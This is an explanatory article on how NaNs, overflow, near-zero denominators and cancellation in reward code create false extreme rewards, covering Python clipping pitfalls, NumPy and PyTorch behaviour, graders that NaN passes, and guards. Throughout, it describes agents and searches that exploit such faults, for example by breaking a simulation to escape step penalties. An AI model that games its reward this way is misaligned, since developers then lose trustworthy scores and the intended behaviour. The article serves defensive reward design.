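# How NaN, overflow and division errors create false extreme rewards, and how to find them before training

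## What are floating-point edge cases, and when do they matter to a reward?

Computers usually calculate with real numbers using floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 16, 32 or 64, and rounds whatever does not fit. Most results are very close to the true values. Floating-point edge cases are the situations where they are not. A result can be too large or too close to zero to store, it can be undefined, as 0/0 is, or it can lose nearly all its correct digits in a subtraction.

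Floating-point edge cases matter in *reward code* because they can corrupt the score it produces. Reward code is the program that computes the score for a system in training, together with any values it reads from a physics simulator. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for higher scores, such as reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and shifts toward those that earned higher rewards; evolutionary search, which copies and varies the best candidates; or a language model revising its own programs. The optimizer receives only a number, so it cannot distinguish a valid high score from a *spurious extreme reward*, which an arithmetic fault has made far larger than the behavior deserves.

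A designer who wants a simulated robot arm to bring its gripper to a target might set the reward to 1/d, where d is the distance between the gripper and the target in meters. The arm earns 2 at half a meter and 100 at one centimeter. The formula is undefined at d = 0, which is where the designer wants the gripper to end up.

### How a computer stores and rounds a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Monniaux (2008) writes it as ±m × 2^e, where m is the *significand*, between 1 and 2, and e is the *exponent*. For example, 6 is +1.5 × 2². The significand's width determines how many digits the number can hold, and the exponent's width determines how large or small it can be. The 32-bit format, binary32, has a 24-bit significand and exponents from −126 to 127.

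Most real numbers fall between two storable ones. Even 0.1 does, because its binary expansion repeats forever. Goldberg shows in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* that a 24-bit significand approximates it as 1.10011001100110011001101 × 2⁻⁴, which is slightly too large. The default rule rounds to the nearest storable number and breaks ties toward the one whose last bit is zero. The gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number itself. Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In the 64-bit format, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1.

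Machine learning and simulation mostly use four floating-point formats. Three belong to IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow. The fourth, bfloat16, came from Google Brain and keeps the 8 exponent bits of binary32 but cuts the significand from 24 bits to 8. The limits below come from *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019). The last column gives the natural logarithm of the largest finite value, and exp(x) overflows when x exceeds it.

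| Format | Largest finite value | Largest relative rounding error | exp(x) overflows above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 65,504 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.1 |
| bfloat16 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 88.7 |
| binary32 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 88.7 |
| binary64 | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 709.8 |

The two 16-bit formats fail in different ways. Binary16 has such a small range that 300 × 300 overflows. Bfloat16 has almost the same range as binary32 but only two to three decimal digits of precision. According to Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, the exponential overflows at an input of 88.7189 in bfloat16 and 88.7228 in binary32. Moving reward code from binary32 to binary16 for speed lowers the overflow point of every exponential from 88.7 to 11.1, even though the formulas stay the same.

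### What the arithmetic returns when it fails

IEEE 754 defines five *exceptions*. When one occurs, the processor by default returns a substitute value and the program keeps running.

| Exception | Example | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0/0, √−1, ∞ − ∞ | a quiet NaN ("not a number") |
| Division by zero | 1/0, log 0 | an infinity |
| Overflow | 300 × 300 in binary16 | an infinity |
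| Underflow | 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ in binary32 | a number very near zero, or zero |
| Inexact | 1/3 | the rounded value |

The entry for overflow applies under default rounding. A program that rounds toward zero gets the largest finite number instead, which looks like an ordinary value.

These defaults exist because infinity is often the right intermediate answer (5 divided by infinity is correctly 0) and because stopping can be worse than continuing. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a number overflowed during conversion to a 16-bit integer and the software had no handler for the resulting trap, an interruption that replaces the default response. William Kahan, the standard's key designer, has pointed out that the default policy would have avoided the accident. But engineers of flight controls and similar systems want no infinities or NaNs at all, as Monniaux explains, because physical quantities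 should stay within known ranges and one bad value contaminates everything computed from it. These engineers can turn the traps on. Some languages also stop automatically on a division by zero, so the arithmetic's defaults don't apply in every program.

Infinities and NaNs spread through later calculations in predictable ways. Infinity plus 7 is infinity, infinity minus infinity is NaN, and almost any calculation with a NaN returns another NaN. A *quiet* NaN does this without raising a new exception. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for two widely used linear algebra libraries, gives the example 3 + NaN = NaN. The standard also provides a status flag for each exception that a program can read afterwards, but the proposal does not rely on these flags because some languages and accelerators, such as graphics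 processors, may offer no access to them. Every ordered comparison with a NaN returns false rather than NaN, and the next section shows how this can turn an error into a passing grade.

The same paper gives an example with four finite numbers, x, x, −x and −x, where x is so large that x + x overflows. The correct sum is 0. Adding from left to right gives +∞, and starting with the two negative numbers gives −∞. Adding the two positive numbers and the two negative numbers separately, then combining the results, gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. The sum is 0 if the first addition combines an x with a −x, because no later addition can then overflow. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run, so a reward that sums large terms can be correct in one run and infinite in another on identical inputs.

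Floating-point zero has a sign. The values +0 and −0 compare as equal, but 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞, so when a denominator rounds to zero, its sign can determine whether the score is the best possible or the worst. The standard also provides *subnormal* numbers, which fill the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary number but carry fewer significant digits. They ensure that a − b is zero only when a equals b. Some hardware replaces them with zero for speed, a setting known as flush-to-zero, and Demmel and colleagues note that this can determine whether c/(a − b) divides by zero. Suppose in binary32 that a − b is 10⁻⁴⁰ and c is 10⁻¹⁰. The quotient is about 10³⁰ with subnormals but infinite with flush-to-zero.

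### How a subtraction can lose the digits

The most deceptive fault is *catastrophic cancellation*, which occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that already contain rounding errors. The leading digits cancel, leaving mostly error. No exception other than "inexact" accompanies it.

Goldberg works an example with three decimal digits. Let b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28, and compute b² − 4ac:

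- b² is 11.1556, which rounds to 11.2.
- 4ac is 11.1264, which rounds to 11.1.
- The computed difference is 0.1. The true difference is 0.0292.

The answer is more than three times the correct value, although each rounded number was off by less than half a percent. The subtraction was exact, since 11.2 − 11.1 is 0.1, but it made the earlier rounding errors large relative to the result. When both inputs are known exactly, the same subtraction does no damage, and Goldberg calls that case benign. A programmer can often avoid the problem by rearranging the formula. For instance, computing x² − y² as (x − y)(x + y) does the subtraction before any rounding.

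The robot arm can have the same problem. If the target is 3 meters along a rail and the gripper stops at 3.005 meters, the reward should be 200. But in bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, or about 16 millimeters here, so both positions round to 3. Their difference is then 0, and the reward is infinite.

### Three things a fault can do

What follows from such an infinity depends on the code around it, and there are three outcomes to keep apart.

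*Breakdown* means that the fault stops training or corrupts it. Many reinforcement learning programs subtract a batch's average reward from each reward in the batch. One reward of +∞ makes the average +∞, so the subtraction turns that reward into NaN and every finite reward into −∞. The next update can spread these values through the network's weights and ruin the run, though the failure is usually visible.

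Numerical errors can also corrupt results without obvious signs. Schröder and colleagues examined ALiBi, a method from 2022 that gives a language model a sense of word order. It subtracts a penalty from the attention score between two words, and the penalty grows with the distance between them. When the model exponentiates the result, the value underflows to zero at long distances, and parts of the model can no longer use distant text. Nobody appears to have reported this before August 2026, although published models such as BLOOM and Falcon-RW use the method. Standard benchmarks barely detected the problem in the team's own small models. But on a test of recalling a passphrase from beyond the training length, a combination of two fixes raised the score from 0.08 to 0.79 out of 1. The same fixes lowered a related recall score from 0.20 to 0.03, so the evidence that the underflow is harmful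 is mixed. ALiBi is not reward code, but it shows that a numerical fault can go unnoticed for years when the usual tests are insensitive to it.

A *harmless* fault leaves the result essentially unchanged, as most underflows do. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of the log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The standard method first subtracts the largest input from every input, so that no exponential exceeds 1. The sum is then at least 1, and any term that underflows was too small to affect it. Without the subtraction, underflow can turn an ordinary answer into −∞. In the arm's case, a cap of 100 on the reward would make the false infinity harmless, because the correct value of 200 would hit the cap too.

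The remaining outcome is the *spurious extreme reward*. An evolutionary search that only ranks candidates by score does no averaging, so an infinite reward puts the arm that missed by 5 millimeters in a tie for first with any arm that touched the target. This happens only if the optimizer can reach the faulty state, the bad value survives until the final score, and it ranks high there. A huge finite reward can have the same effect and will pass checks that look only for NaNs and infinities. A simulator fault may look even more ordinary, as in a well-known aircraft-braking case where the reward code treated an overflowed force as a gentle one.

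### Why search finds rare faults

Ordinary testing gives weak protection against floating-point edge cases. A function of two binary32 inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second, so testers sample. If a fault occurs in one state in a million, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of hitting it, and its effect on the sample average would be small unless the bad value were enormous or non-finite.

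A fault that affects one evaluation in a million can still dominate training. Training may involve ten million evaluations, which makes at least one hit nearly certain. After that, hits are no longer independent, because the optimizer favors candidates that trigger the fault. For example, an evolutionary search with 1,000 candidates might keep the best 100 in each generation and make ten copies of each. If the copies inherit the behavior that triggers the fault, one candidate with a spurious extreme reward becomes 10, then 100, then the whole population in three generations. Often the optimizer doesn't need to find the fault by chance. If the reward is 1/d, where d is the gripper's distance from the target, it rises steadily as the gripper approaches, so every improvement leads toward d = 0, where the division fails.

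*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same dynamic with a buffer overflow, a memory error unrelated to numerical overflow. For an agent that discovers one in its reward function, exploiting it is a valid strategy like any other, and once the agent has an easy source of high reward it "won't be inclined to stop." *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) collects around 60 cases in which a system satisfied its objective as written without achieving the intended result, and argues that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one never reaches. In one case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. The error there was in the formula. A designer who reviews only the formula will miss a numerical fault,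 because the score can be wrong even when the formula is right.

*How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for the fastest program to factor many matrices at once on a graphics processor. The contest drew about 15,000 submissions, each of which had to pass the host's tests to be ranked. When several collaborators later ran some of the leading programs on matrix sizes outside those tests, the programs crashed because they handled only the sizes in the test code. One invited winner had read neither the problem specification nor the code that a language model had written for the entry. This was overfitting to a test, not an arithmetic fault, but programs can overfit to tests for arithmetic faults in the same way. Passing a test suite is much weaker evidence about untested inputs when thousands of candidates have competed to pass it than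 when it is applied once to a program written without it.

If a fault sits at an isolated point surrounded by flat scores, a search that follows local improvements has nothing to guide it there. A NaN may end the run before the optimizer can exploit it. A fault's rarity under random inputs is therefore a poor guide to its danger. It matters more whether rising scores lead toward the fault and whether the optimizer receives the bad value as a good score.

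## How does reward code turn a NaN or an infinity into a good score?

A NaN doesn't help an optimizer unless later code converts it to an ordinary number or a place in a ranking, and the result happens to be good. That code usually has a sensible purpose, such as keeping a score within its range, comparing an error with a tolerance, or cleaning up bad values before training.

### When nothing converts the NaN

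A NaN that reaches the learner unchanged usually breaks training, because the next update spreads it through the network's weights. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a documentation page for the popular reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, warns that this can leave a model "completely corrupted" without crashing the program. The library includes a wrapper that detects NaNs and infinities.

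The run is lost, but the faulty behavior was not reinforced, because the update destroyed the whole network.

A NaN that reaches the learner can lose a programmer a week of training, but many of the quick ways to block it create a worse problem.

### Clipping a NaN to a perfect score

Suppose that a reward should lie between 0 and 1, and that x is the raw score. A common way to write this in Python is:

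```
reward = max(0.0, min(1.0, x))
```

The line turns −3 into 0, leaves 0.4 alone and turns 7 into 1. It turns NaN into 1, the top score.

The cause is the way Python searches for a minimum. A post on the Python mailing list (2020) gives a simplified version of the code, which takes the first argument as the smallest so far and replaces it only when a later argument is smaller. With x = NaN, the line runs as follows:

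1. `min(1.0, x)` starts with 1.0 as the smallest value so far.
2. It tests whether NaN is less than 1.0. Every ordered comparison with a NaN is false, so 1.0 stays.
3. `max(0.0, 1.0)` returns 1.0.

Python's `max` works the same way as `min`, with the comparison reversed. When one of two arguments is NaN, both functions return whichever came first, so a small change to the line, such as swapping the arguments, can produce a very different score.

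| Expression | Result when x is NaN | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `max(0.0, min(1.0, x))` | 1.0 | The inner `min` keeps 1.0 |
| `min(1.0, max(0.0, x))` | 0.0 | The inner `max` keeps 0.0 |
| `min(max(x, 0.0), 1.0)` | NaN | x comes first both times |

The line can be written in eight ways, because either function can go on the outside and each can take its arguments in either order. All eight give the same result for every ordinary number, so tests on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them. For NaN, three return 1, three return 0 and two return NaN. A reviewer who reads the line as "clip to the range from 0 to 1" has no reason to question it.

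Python's developers know about the problem. A 2016 post on the Python mailing list called the built-in `max` wrong because `max(nan, 1)` gives NaN while `max(1, nan)` gives 1. Hettinger (2021), in *Inconsistent results for min() and max() with math.nan as argument*, suggested treating NaN as less than every other number. Under that rule all eight versions would return 0, but Python has kept the standard comparisons.

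Infinity can become a good score even when the clipping code works correctly. All eight versions turn +∞ into 1, and so do smooth squashing functions such as tanh, which approaches 1 for large inputs. If the reward is a robot's forward speed and the simulator fails and produces an infinite speed, clipping gives that run the same score as a perfect one, and the clipped reward no longer shows that the simulator failed.

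### The same operations in NumPy and PyTorch

Reward code often scores thousands of runs at once with an array library such as NumPy or PyTorch, both of which clip more safely than Python's built-in functions. NumPy defines `clip` as a `maximum` followed by a `minimum`, and its `maximum` returns NaN if either argument is NaN. PyTorch's `torch.maximum` follows the same rule. PyTorch's clipping function, `clamp`, used to return NaN when the score was NaN but not when a limit was. Gimelshein's code change, *make clamp_min/max use minimum/maximum kernels*, extended the rule to limits given as arrays.

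Other functions in the same libraries discard the NaN, and the two libraries disagree about where it belongs in a descending sort.

| Operation on a NaN | NumPy | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Clip to a range | NaN | NaN |
| `maximum` of NaN and 0 | NaN | NaN |
| `fmax` of NaN and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ascending sort | NaN last | NaN last |
| Descending sort | NaN last | NaN first |
| `nan_to_num` | 0 | 0 |

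Unlike `maximum`, NumPy's `fmax` and PyTorch's `torch.fmax` ignore a NaN and return the other number. NumPy's developers argued over this in 2008. Robert Kern defended the behavior because it follows the 1999 standard for the C language. Van der Walt (2008), in *nan, sign, and all that*, was not persuaded: "It worries me greatly that NaN's pop up in operations and then disappear again." Kern's rule suits a table of measurements in which NaN marks a missing entry, since the maximum of the remaining entries is still meaningful. In reward code, a NaN normally marks a failed calculation, so van der Walt's worry is justified.

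An optimizer that ranks candidates by score can select broken ones if its sort puts NaN at the wrong end. Suppose an evolutionary search keeps its best 100 candidates by sorting the scores in ascending order and taking the last 100. NumPy's `sort` puts NaN at the end, so the search keeps candidates with NaN scores ahead of all others. Version 2.5 added an option for descending order, which also puts NaN at the end, so a program that takes the first 100 from that list keeps a NaN only if fewer than 100 candidates have real scores. PyTorch's *kthvalue consistency with sort in the presence of NaN* describes a sort that treats NaN as larger than any number, which places it first in descending order. Switching from NumPy's descending sort to PyTorch's can therefore move a candidate with a NaN score from last place to first.

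Picking the highest score has the same problem. In an example from NumPy's documentation, the scores are NaN, 4, 2 and 3. The function `argmax`, which returns the position of the largest value, picks the NaN, while `nanargmax` picks the 4. Python's `sorted` is less predictable. It returns the list 3, NaN, 1 unchanged, because NaN is not less than 3 and 1 is not less than NaN, so the list passes as already sorted.

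In a ranking, then, a NaN can win without any conversion to a number, because the search never does arithmetic on the score.

Results can also change with the software version and the hardware:

- ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, once turned NaN into 0 in PyTorch and later returned NaN, according to a thread on PyTorch Forums, *ReLU turns nan into zeros*.
- PyTorch's developers had to correct `clamp` separately for Apple's graphics processors, in PyTorch's *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly*.
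- Triton, a language for writing programs that run on graphics processors, has a `clamp` that does not promise to pass on a NaN unless the programmer asks for it.
- NVIDIA warns that `argmax` in cuPyNumeric, its parallel counterpart to NumPy, may give different results from NumPy's when an array contains NaN.

A test of the clipping code on a laptop is therefore weak evidence of how the code will behave in a training run on other hardware. Feeding one NaN through the complete reward code on the training machine takes a few minutes and shows how the path it takes through the program handles NaN.

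### Tests that a NaN passes

Some rewards depend on a pass or a fail. A grader might run a candidate program, measure the error of its output against a reference answer, and reward the candidate if the error is small enough. The obvious test is:

```
if error > tolerance:
    fail()
```

If the error is NaN, the comparison is false, the grader never calls `fail`, and the candidate passes. A program that returns NaN for every question would get full marks. The safe version asks for proof of success:

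```
if not (error <= tolerance):
    fail()
```

The comparison is again false for NaN, but `not` makes the condition true, so the candidate fails. The two tests give the same result for all ordinary numbers and for infinite errors. Some compiler options remove this protection by letting the compiler assume that NaN never occurs.

The NaN may also disappear before the test. A grader that checks many outputs often keeps a running record of the largest error:

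```
worst = max(worst, error)
```

When the new error is NaN, Python's `max` returns its first argument, which is the worst error so far. Errors of 0.001, NaN and 0.002 therefore give a worst error of 0.002, and even the safe test passes the candidate. Swapping the arguments hardly helps. The NaN then becomes the worst error, but the next ordinary error replaces it, so only a NaN in the last position reaches the test.

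The tolerance also needs checking, because graders often set it in proportion to the size of the reference answer. If that answer overflows, the tolerance becomes infinite and the grader accepts any finite error.

*Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) provides a small sample of how often programmers overlook NaN in comparisons. The paper adds floating-point support to Stainless, a tool that tries to prove stated properties of Scala programs, and tests it on functions drawn at random from open-source GitHub projects. After excluding functions that did no floating-point arithmetic or that Stainless could not handle, 103 functions from 41 projects remained. Nine of the 103 compared floating-point numbers. All nine lacked proper handling of NaN, and two of them returned a valid-looking output when the input was NaN.

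One of the functions calculates how far an object lies outside the edge of a map. If the position is below the minimum or above the maximum, the function returns the distance to that limit. Otherwise it returns 0 because, according to a comment in the code, the object must be inside the map. A NaN position fails both comparisons, so the function returns 0. If a reward subtracted this distance as a penalty for leaving the arena, a robot whose position had become NaN would receive no penalty.

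Stainless found these cases automatically. At every comparison, it requires that neither side be NaN, then searches for an input that violates this requirement. It produced a concrete example for each unsafe comparison in the sample. It checks conversions to integers the same way, and the two functions that contained them were both unsafe. In Scala, converting NaN to an integer gives 0, and converting a number too large for a 32-bit integer gives the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647. A score stored as an integer can therefore show no sign of the fault.

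Nine functions are too few to estimate a rate, and none of them was reward code. Gilot and colleagues note that the comparisons in most of the nine would be safe if the inputs were guaranteed never to be NaN. The study shows that programmers leave out the check, but it doesn't show that NaNs are common. In ordinary software the omission may never matter. Assuming that inputs are never NaN is less justified in reward code, because optimization favors whatever rare inputs score well.

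For 82% of the test files from GitHub, Stainless either proved the stated properties or found a genuine violation. Functions such as the exponential and the sine were the main difficulty, because Stainless has only a few facts to work with about each, such as its range. In 8 of the 19 files that used them, it reported violations that could not happen.

### How infinities make new NaNs in a weighted sum

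Reward code can create a NaN from infinities, or even from finite numbers, without receiving one from the simulator or dividing zero by zero. In *Correct Approximation of IEEE 754 Floating-Point Arithmetic for Program Verification*, Bagnara, Bagnara and colleagues (2019) call an operation that returns NaN from non-NaN inputs a *numeric-to-NaN transition*. They found one in the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used collection of mathematical routines. Given −∞, a function for computing Bessel functions divides infinity by infinity, stores the resulting NaN as its answer and returns the code for success, so a grader that checked only the return code would accept the answer.

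Weighted sums are a likely place for such transitions in reward code, because designers often build a reward from several terms. For a walking robot the sum might be:

reward = 1 × progress − 0.01 × energy + 0 × style

The designer tried a style term, decided against it and set its weight to 0. Suppose the simulated robot then flies apart and some of the terms overflow. The program clips the sum with the first version of the line above, `max(0.0, min(1.0, x))`.

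| Terms that overflow to +∞ | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −∞ | 0 |
| Energy and progress | ∞ − ∞ = NaN | 1 |
| Energy and style | 0 × ∞ = NaN | 1 |

When only the energy term overflows, the robot correctly gets the lowest score. If a second term also overflows, the robot gets the highest possible score. This happens even if the designer tried to switch off the second term by giving it a weight of zero, because zero times infinity is NaN rather than zero.

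Masks fail in the same way. Programs that simulate many robots at once often multiply each reward by a flag that is 1 for a robot still standing and 0 for one that has fallen. A fallen robot with an infinite reward then gets NaN, not 0. Reward code can avoid both problems by leaving unused terms out of the sum and by using a conditional, instead of multiplying by a flag, to set a fallen robot's reward to 0.

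Finite inputs can also produce a NaN, as Gilot and colleagues found in a function from Apache Spark, a framework for processing large data sets. The function computes exp(2 × label × prediction) as part of a longer formula. If the label is huge and the prediction is 0, the exponent should be 0. But the program multiplies from left to right, so 2 × label overflows to infinity first, and infinity times 0 is NaN. Regrouping the multiplications fixed this, and the Stainless verifier then proved that the function never returns NaN for finite inputs.

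### The replacement trap

Many programs replace bad values using NumPy's `nan_to_num` or PyTorch's `torch.nan_to_num`. By default, both functions turn NaN into 0 and infinity into the largest finite number. Training no longer crashes, but the programmer has now set a reward for breaking the arithmetic, perhaps without realizing it.

Zero is the best possible score if every ordinary reward is negative, even though it looks neutral. All-negative rewards are common because designers often penalize an agent for each step to make it finish quickly.

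Suppose a task lasts at most 100 steps and gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a target. An agent that reaches it in 40 steps scores −40, and one that never reaches it scores −100. If a violent movement makes the agent's position NaN at the fifth step, the position stays NaN because each later position depends on the one before, and the reward stays NaN too.

| What happens | Total score |
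|---|---|
| Agent reaches the target at step 40 | −40 |
| Agent never reaches the target | −100 |
| NaN from step 5 on, and the program scores each NaN as 0 | −4 |
| NaN at step 5, and the program ends the episode without a penalty | −4 |

An agent that causes a NaN outscores the skilled agent by 36 points. If it caused the NaN on the first step, it would score 0, which is higher than any run with valid arithmetic can score. Ending the episode at the NaN has the same effect as scoring the NaN as 0, because both remove the penalties for the remaining steps. Plain Python raises an error on division by zero, and code that catches the error and returns a reward of 0 has the same effect.

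A moderate penalty may not remove the incentive to break the simulation. With a penalty of 10, the broken run scores −14, still better than the skilled agent's −40. With a penalty of 50, it scores −54, which is worse than −40 but much better than the −100 for failing to reach the target. An untrained agent seldom reaches the target, so early in training it is effectively choosing between −100 and −54, and it learns to break the simulation. Once all its episodes end at step 5, it has little chance of discovering that the target is worth reaching.

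Replacing NaN with 0 can be safe where ordinary rewards are positive. A robot that receives 1 for every step it stays upright gains nothing from a NaN that scores 0, and it loses future rewards if the episode ends. But if a programmer copies the same code to a task that penalizes each step, a NaN scores better than an ordinary step. Even where total rewards are positive, the code is unsafe if it cleans each term separately, because changing a NaN penalty to 0 removes that penalty from the total.

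Replacing infinity with the largest finite number creates a different distortion. Suppose one of 64 runs in a batch gets 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number in binary32, and the other 63 get ordinary rewards. If the program normalizes the rewards in binary64 by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, the broken run gets about +7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13. Good and bad runs among those 63 then look identical, and nearly all the reinforcement goes to the broken run. In binary32, the squares in the standard deviation overflow, the program divides by infinity, and all 64 runs get 0, so the agent learns nothing from the batch even though every reward in it is finite.

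### Guards that leave nothing to gain

The repair starts with the order of operations. The program should test whether a value is finite before it clips, replaces or compares it:

```
if not math.isfinite(x):
    reward = INVALID
else:
    reward = max(0.0, min(1.0, x))
```

`isfinite` returns false for NaN and for both infinities. A check after the clip would miss the error, because the clip has already produced an ordinary 1.0. Testing only the final sum would also miss a NaN position, because the map function turns it into a distance of 0 and the sum looks normal. The program needs to test the values it reads from the simulator, and each term before adding it to the others.

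One option is to give an invalid run a score that no valid run can fall below. If valid scores lie between 0 and 1, INVALID could be 0, which ties with the worst valid run, or −1, which is strictly worse. In the 100-step task, the program could end the episode at the NaN and subtract 100. A failure at step 5 would then score −104, and a failure at the first step would score −100, the same as never reaching the target.

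Giving failed runs the lowest score has three drawbacks. First, it requires a known lower limit, so if the rewards have none, the designer must first impose one on the valid runs. Second, it discourages all behavior near the fault, including good behavior. The robot arm rewarded with 1/d is the extreme case, because the formula fails at d = 0 and the guard would give the lowest score to an arm that hits its target exactly. In that case the designer has to change the formula. Third, a needlessly harsh penalty makes the differences between the other scores tiny after normalization. If one run in a batch of 64 gets −1,000 while the rest lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 124, and normalization shrinks the gap between the best and worst valid runs from 1 to 0.008. A penalty just below the valid range still ranks the failed run last and preserves more of that gap.

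The other choice is to discard invalid runs. This keeps artificial numbers out of the training data and suits faults that have nothing to do with the agent's behavior, such as a failing machine. In an evolutionary search, discarding a candidate removes it permanently, which is as strong as giving it the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, discarding a run leaves the agent unchanged, as if the run had scored exactly the batch's average. If the average in the 100-step task is −80, a valid run that fails with −100 makes the agent's behavior in that run less likely, but a broken run does not, so an agent that is about to fail can avoid this penalty by breaking the simulation.

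Retrying invalid runs makes this worse. If the program restarts each one from a new random position until it gets a valid run, an agent that breaks the simulation from difficult positions is scored only on the easy ones.

Averages over test cases have the same weakness. Suppose a candidate scores 0.9 on five easy cases and 0.1 on five hard ones, for a mean of 0.5. If it returns NaN on the hard cases and the grader uses NumPy's `nanmean`, which skips NaNs, its mean rises to 0.9. Counting each NaN as 0 gives 0.45, slightly below the original 0.5. A designer who discards runs anyway should at least record how many, because a share that grows during training may mean that optimization is favoring candidates that return NaN where they would otherwise score low.

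## How do near-zero denominators and cancellation produce huge finite rewards?

A false reward of one billion is finite, so it passes any finiteness test. To recognize it as an error, you have to know something about the task, such as that no step can be worth more than about 100. Most of these false rewards come from dividing by a number close to zero. The denominator can be that small because of the agent's actions or because subtracting two nearly equal numbers lost most of their significant digits.

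### When one step outweighs an episode

The robot arm from the first section earns 1/d at each step, where d is its distance from the target in meters.

| Distance | Reward for one step |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 10 |
| 0.001 m | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ m | 1,000,000,000 |

With a reward of 1/distance in meters, an episode of 1,000 steps at 10 centimeters gives a total of 10,000. A single step at one nanometer gives as much as 100,000 such episodes. Moving from a millimeter to a nanometer, the width of a few atoms, multiplies the reward by a million but is worthless for the task. The division is correct, but the formula rewards changes in the meaningless last digits of a simulated position.

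The spike also changes which behavior is best. An arm that holds still one centimeter from the target earns 100 per step. Another arm swings past the target along a rail, so that its distance at each step is equally likely to be anything up to 10 centimeters. It earns less than 20 on half of its steps, but if its closest approach is a nanometer, it averages about 184 per step, which is more than the still arm earns. The standard deviation of its per-step reward is about 100,000, so a learner would need about 100 million steps to measure the average to within 10. Most batches make swinging look worse than its true average, and an occasional batch makes it look far better.

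The maximum size of the spike depends on where the designer put the origin. In binary32, neighboring positions near 3 meters are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ meters apart, so the largest finite reward for a target there is about 4.2 million. Positions near zero can be far closer together, so the same formula can return 10³⁸ when the target is at the origin.

Inverse distances appear in published rewards. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Environment for Particle Robot Navigation and Object Manipulation* (2022) rewards an agent for the distance it moves toward a goal. Within a threshold distance, it multiplies that reward by the threshold and divides by the remaining distance, to help training converge as the agent finishes its approach. With a threshold of 1 meter, a step from 10 centimeters to 1 millimeter earns 0.099/0.001 = 99. The step back loses only 0.099/0.1 = 0.99, because the division uses the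 new, larger distance. The formula implies that, unless the episode ends at the goal, an agent can earn about 98 per round trip by moving back and forth beside it.

### Carbon atoms at a single point

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that may have found such a singularity. William Punch and physicists he worked with hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search scored each arrangement by its energy in this model, with lower energy being better. The search reached very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point in space.

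The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the physics model had not handled the edge case. After the physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from coinciding, the search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The account gives no energy formula, so any explanation of the low energy is an inference. A plausible one starts from a common type of formula for the energy of two atoms at distance r:

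energy = A × exp(−B × r) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula behaves well at normal distances, but as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows 64-fold each time the distance halves. With C = 1, the attraction term is already −10¹² at r = 0.01, so a search for low energy would push the atoms together. The cause could also have been code that skips pairs at zero distance, in which case atoms at the same point would not repel each other. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions rather than software bugs. It is good evidence that optimizers exploit states a physical model was never meant to cover, but weaker evidence about floating-point arithmetic.

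### Ratios that reward doing almost nothing

A designer who wants an efficient walking robot might reward meters traveled per joule of energy. A robot that walks 10 meters on 50 joules scores 0.2. A robot that stands still scores a million if simulation error moves it a micrometer while its motors use 10⁻¹² joules.

Relative errors have the same weakness. If the correct answer is 10⁻¹² and a program is off by 10⁻⁶, the relative error is a million, and that one case decides the ranking when errors are averaged over 100 cases. A reward for improvement, such as old error divided by new error, can also become huge when the new error is close to zero. Halving the error gives a reward of 2. But if two rounded numbers happen to agree to the last few digits and the new error comes out as 10⁻¹⁶, an old error of 0.01 gives a reward of 10¹⁴.

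Finance offers a published example. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, train a trading agent on a daily version of it:

reward = (B × ΔA − ½ × A × ΔB) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Here A and B are running averages of the return and of its square, up to the day before. ΔA is today's return minus A, and ΔB is today's squared return minus B. Each day moves the averages 1/252 of the way toward the new values, 252 being roughly the number of trading days in a year. Both averages start at zero, so the first reward is 0/0 and any working program needs a special case for it. The second day can be worse, because the result is finite:

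| First day's return | Second day's return | Second day's reward |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | +1% | about 8 |
| +0.01% | +1% | about −78,000 |
| −0.01% | +1% | about +81,000 |

The same gain on the second day produces a huge positive or negative reward depending on the sign of a negligible return the day before. These spikes fade as the averages include more returns, and Sood and colleagues' agent performed well in tests on historical prices, so a spike at the start of an episode does not necessarily ruin training.

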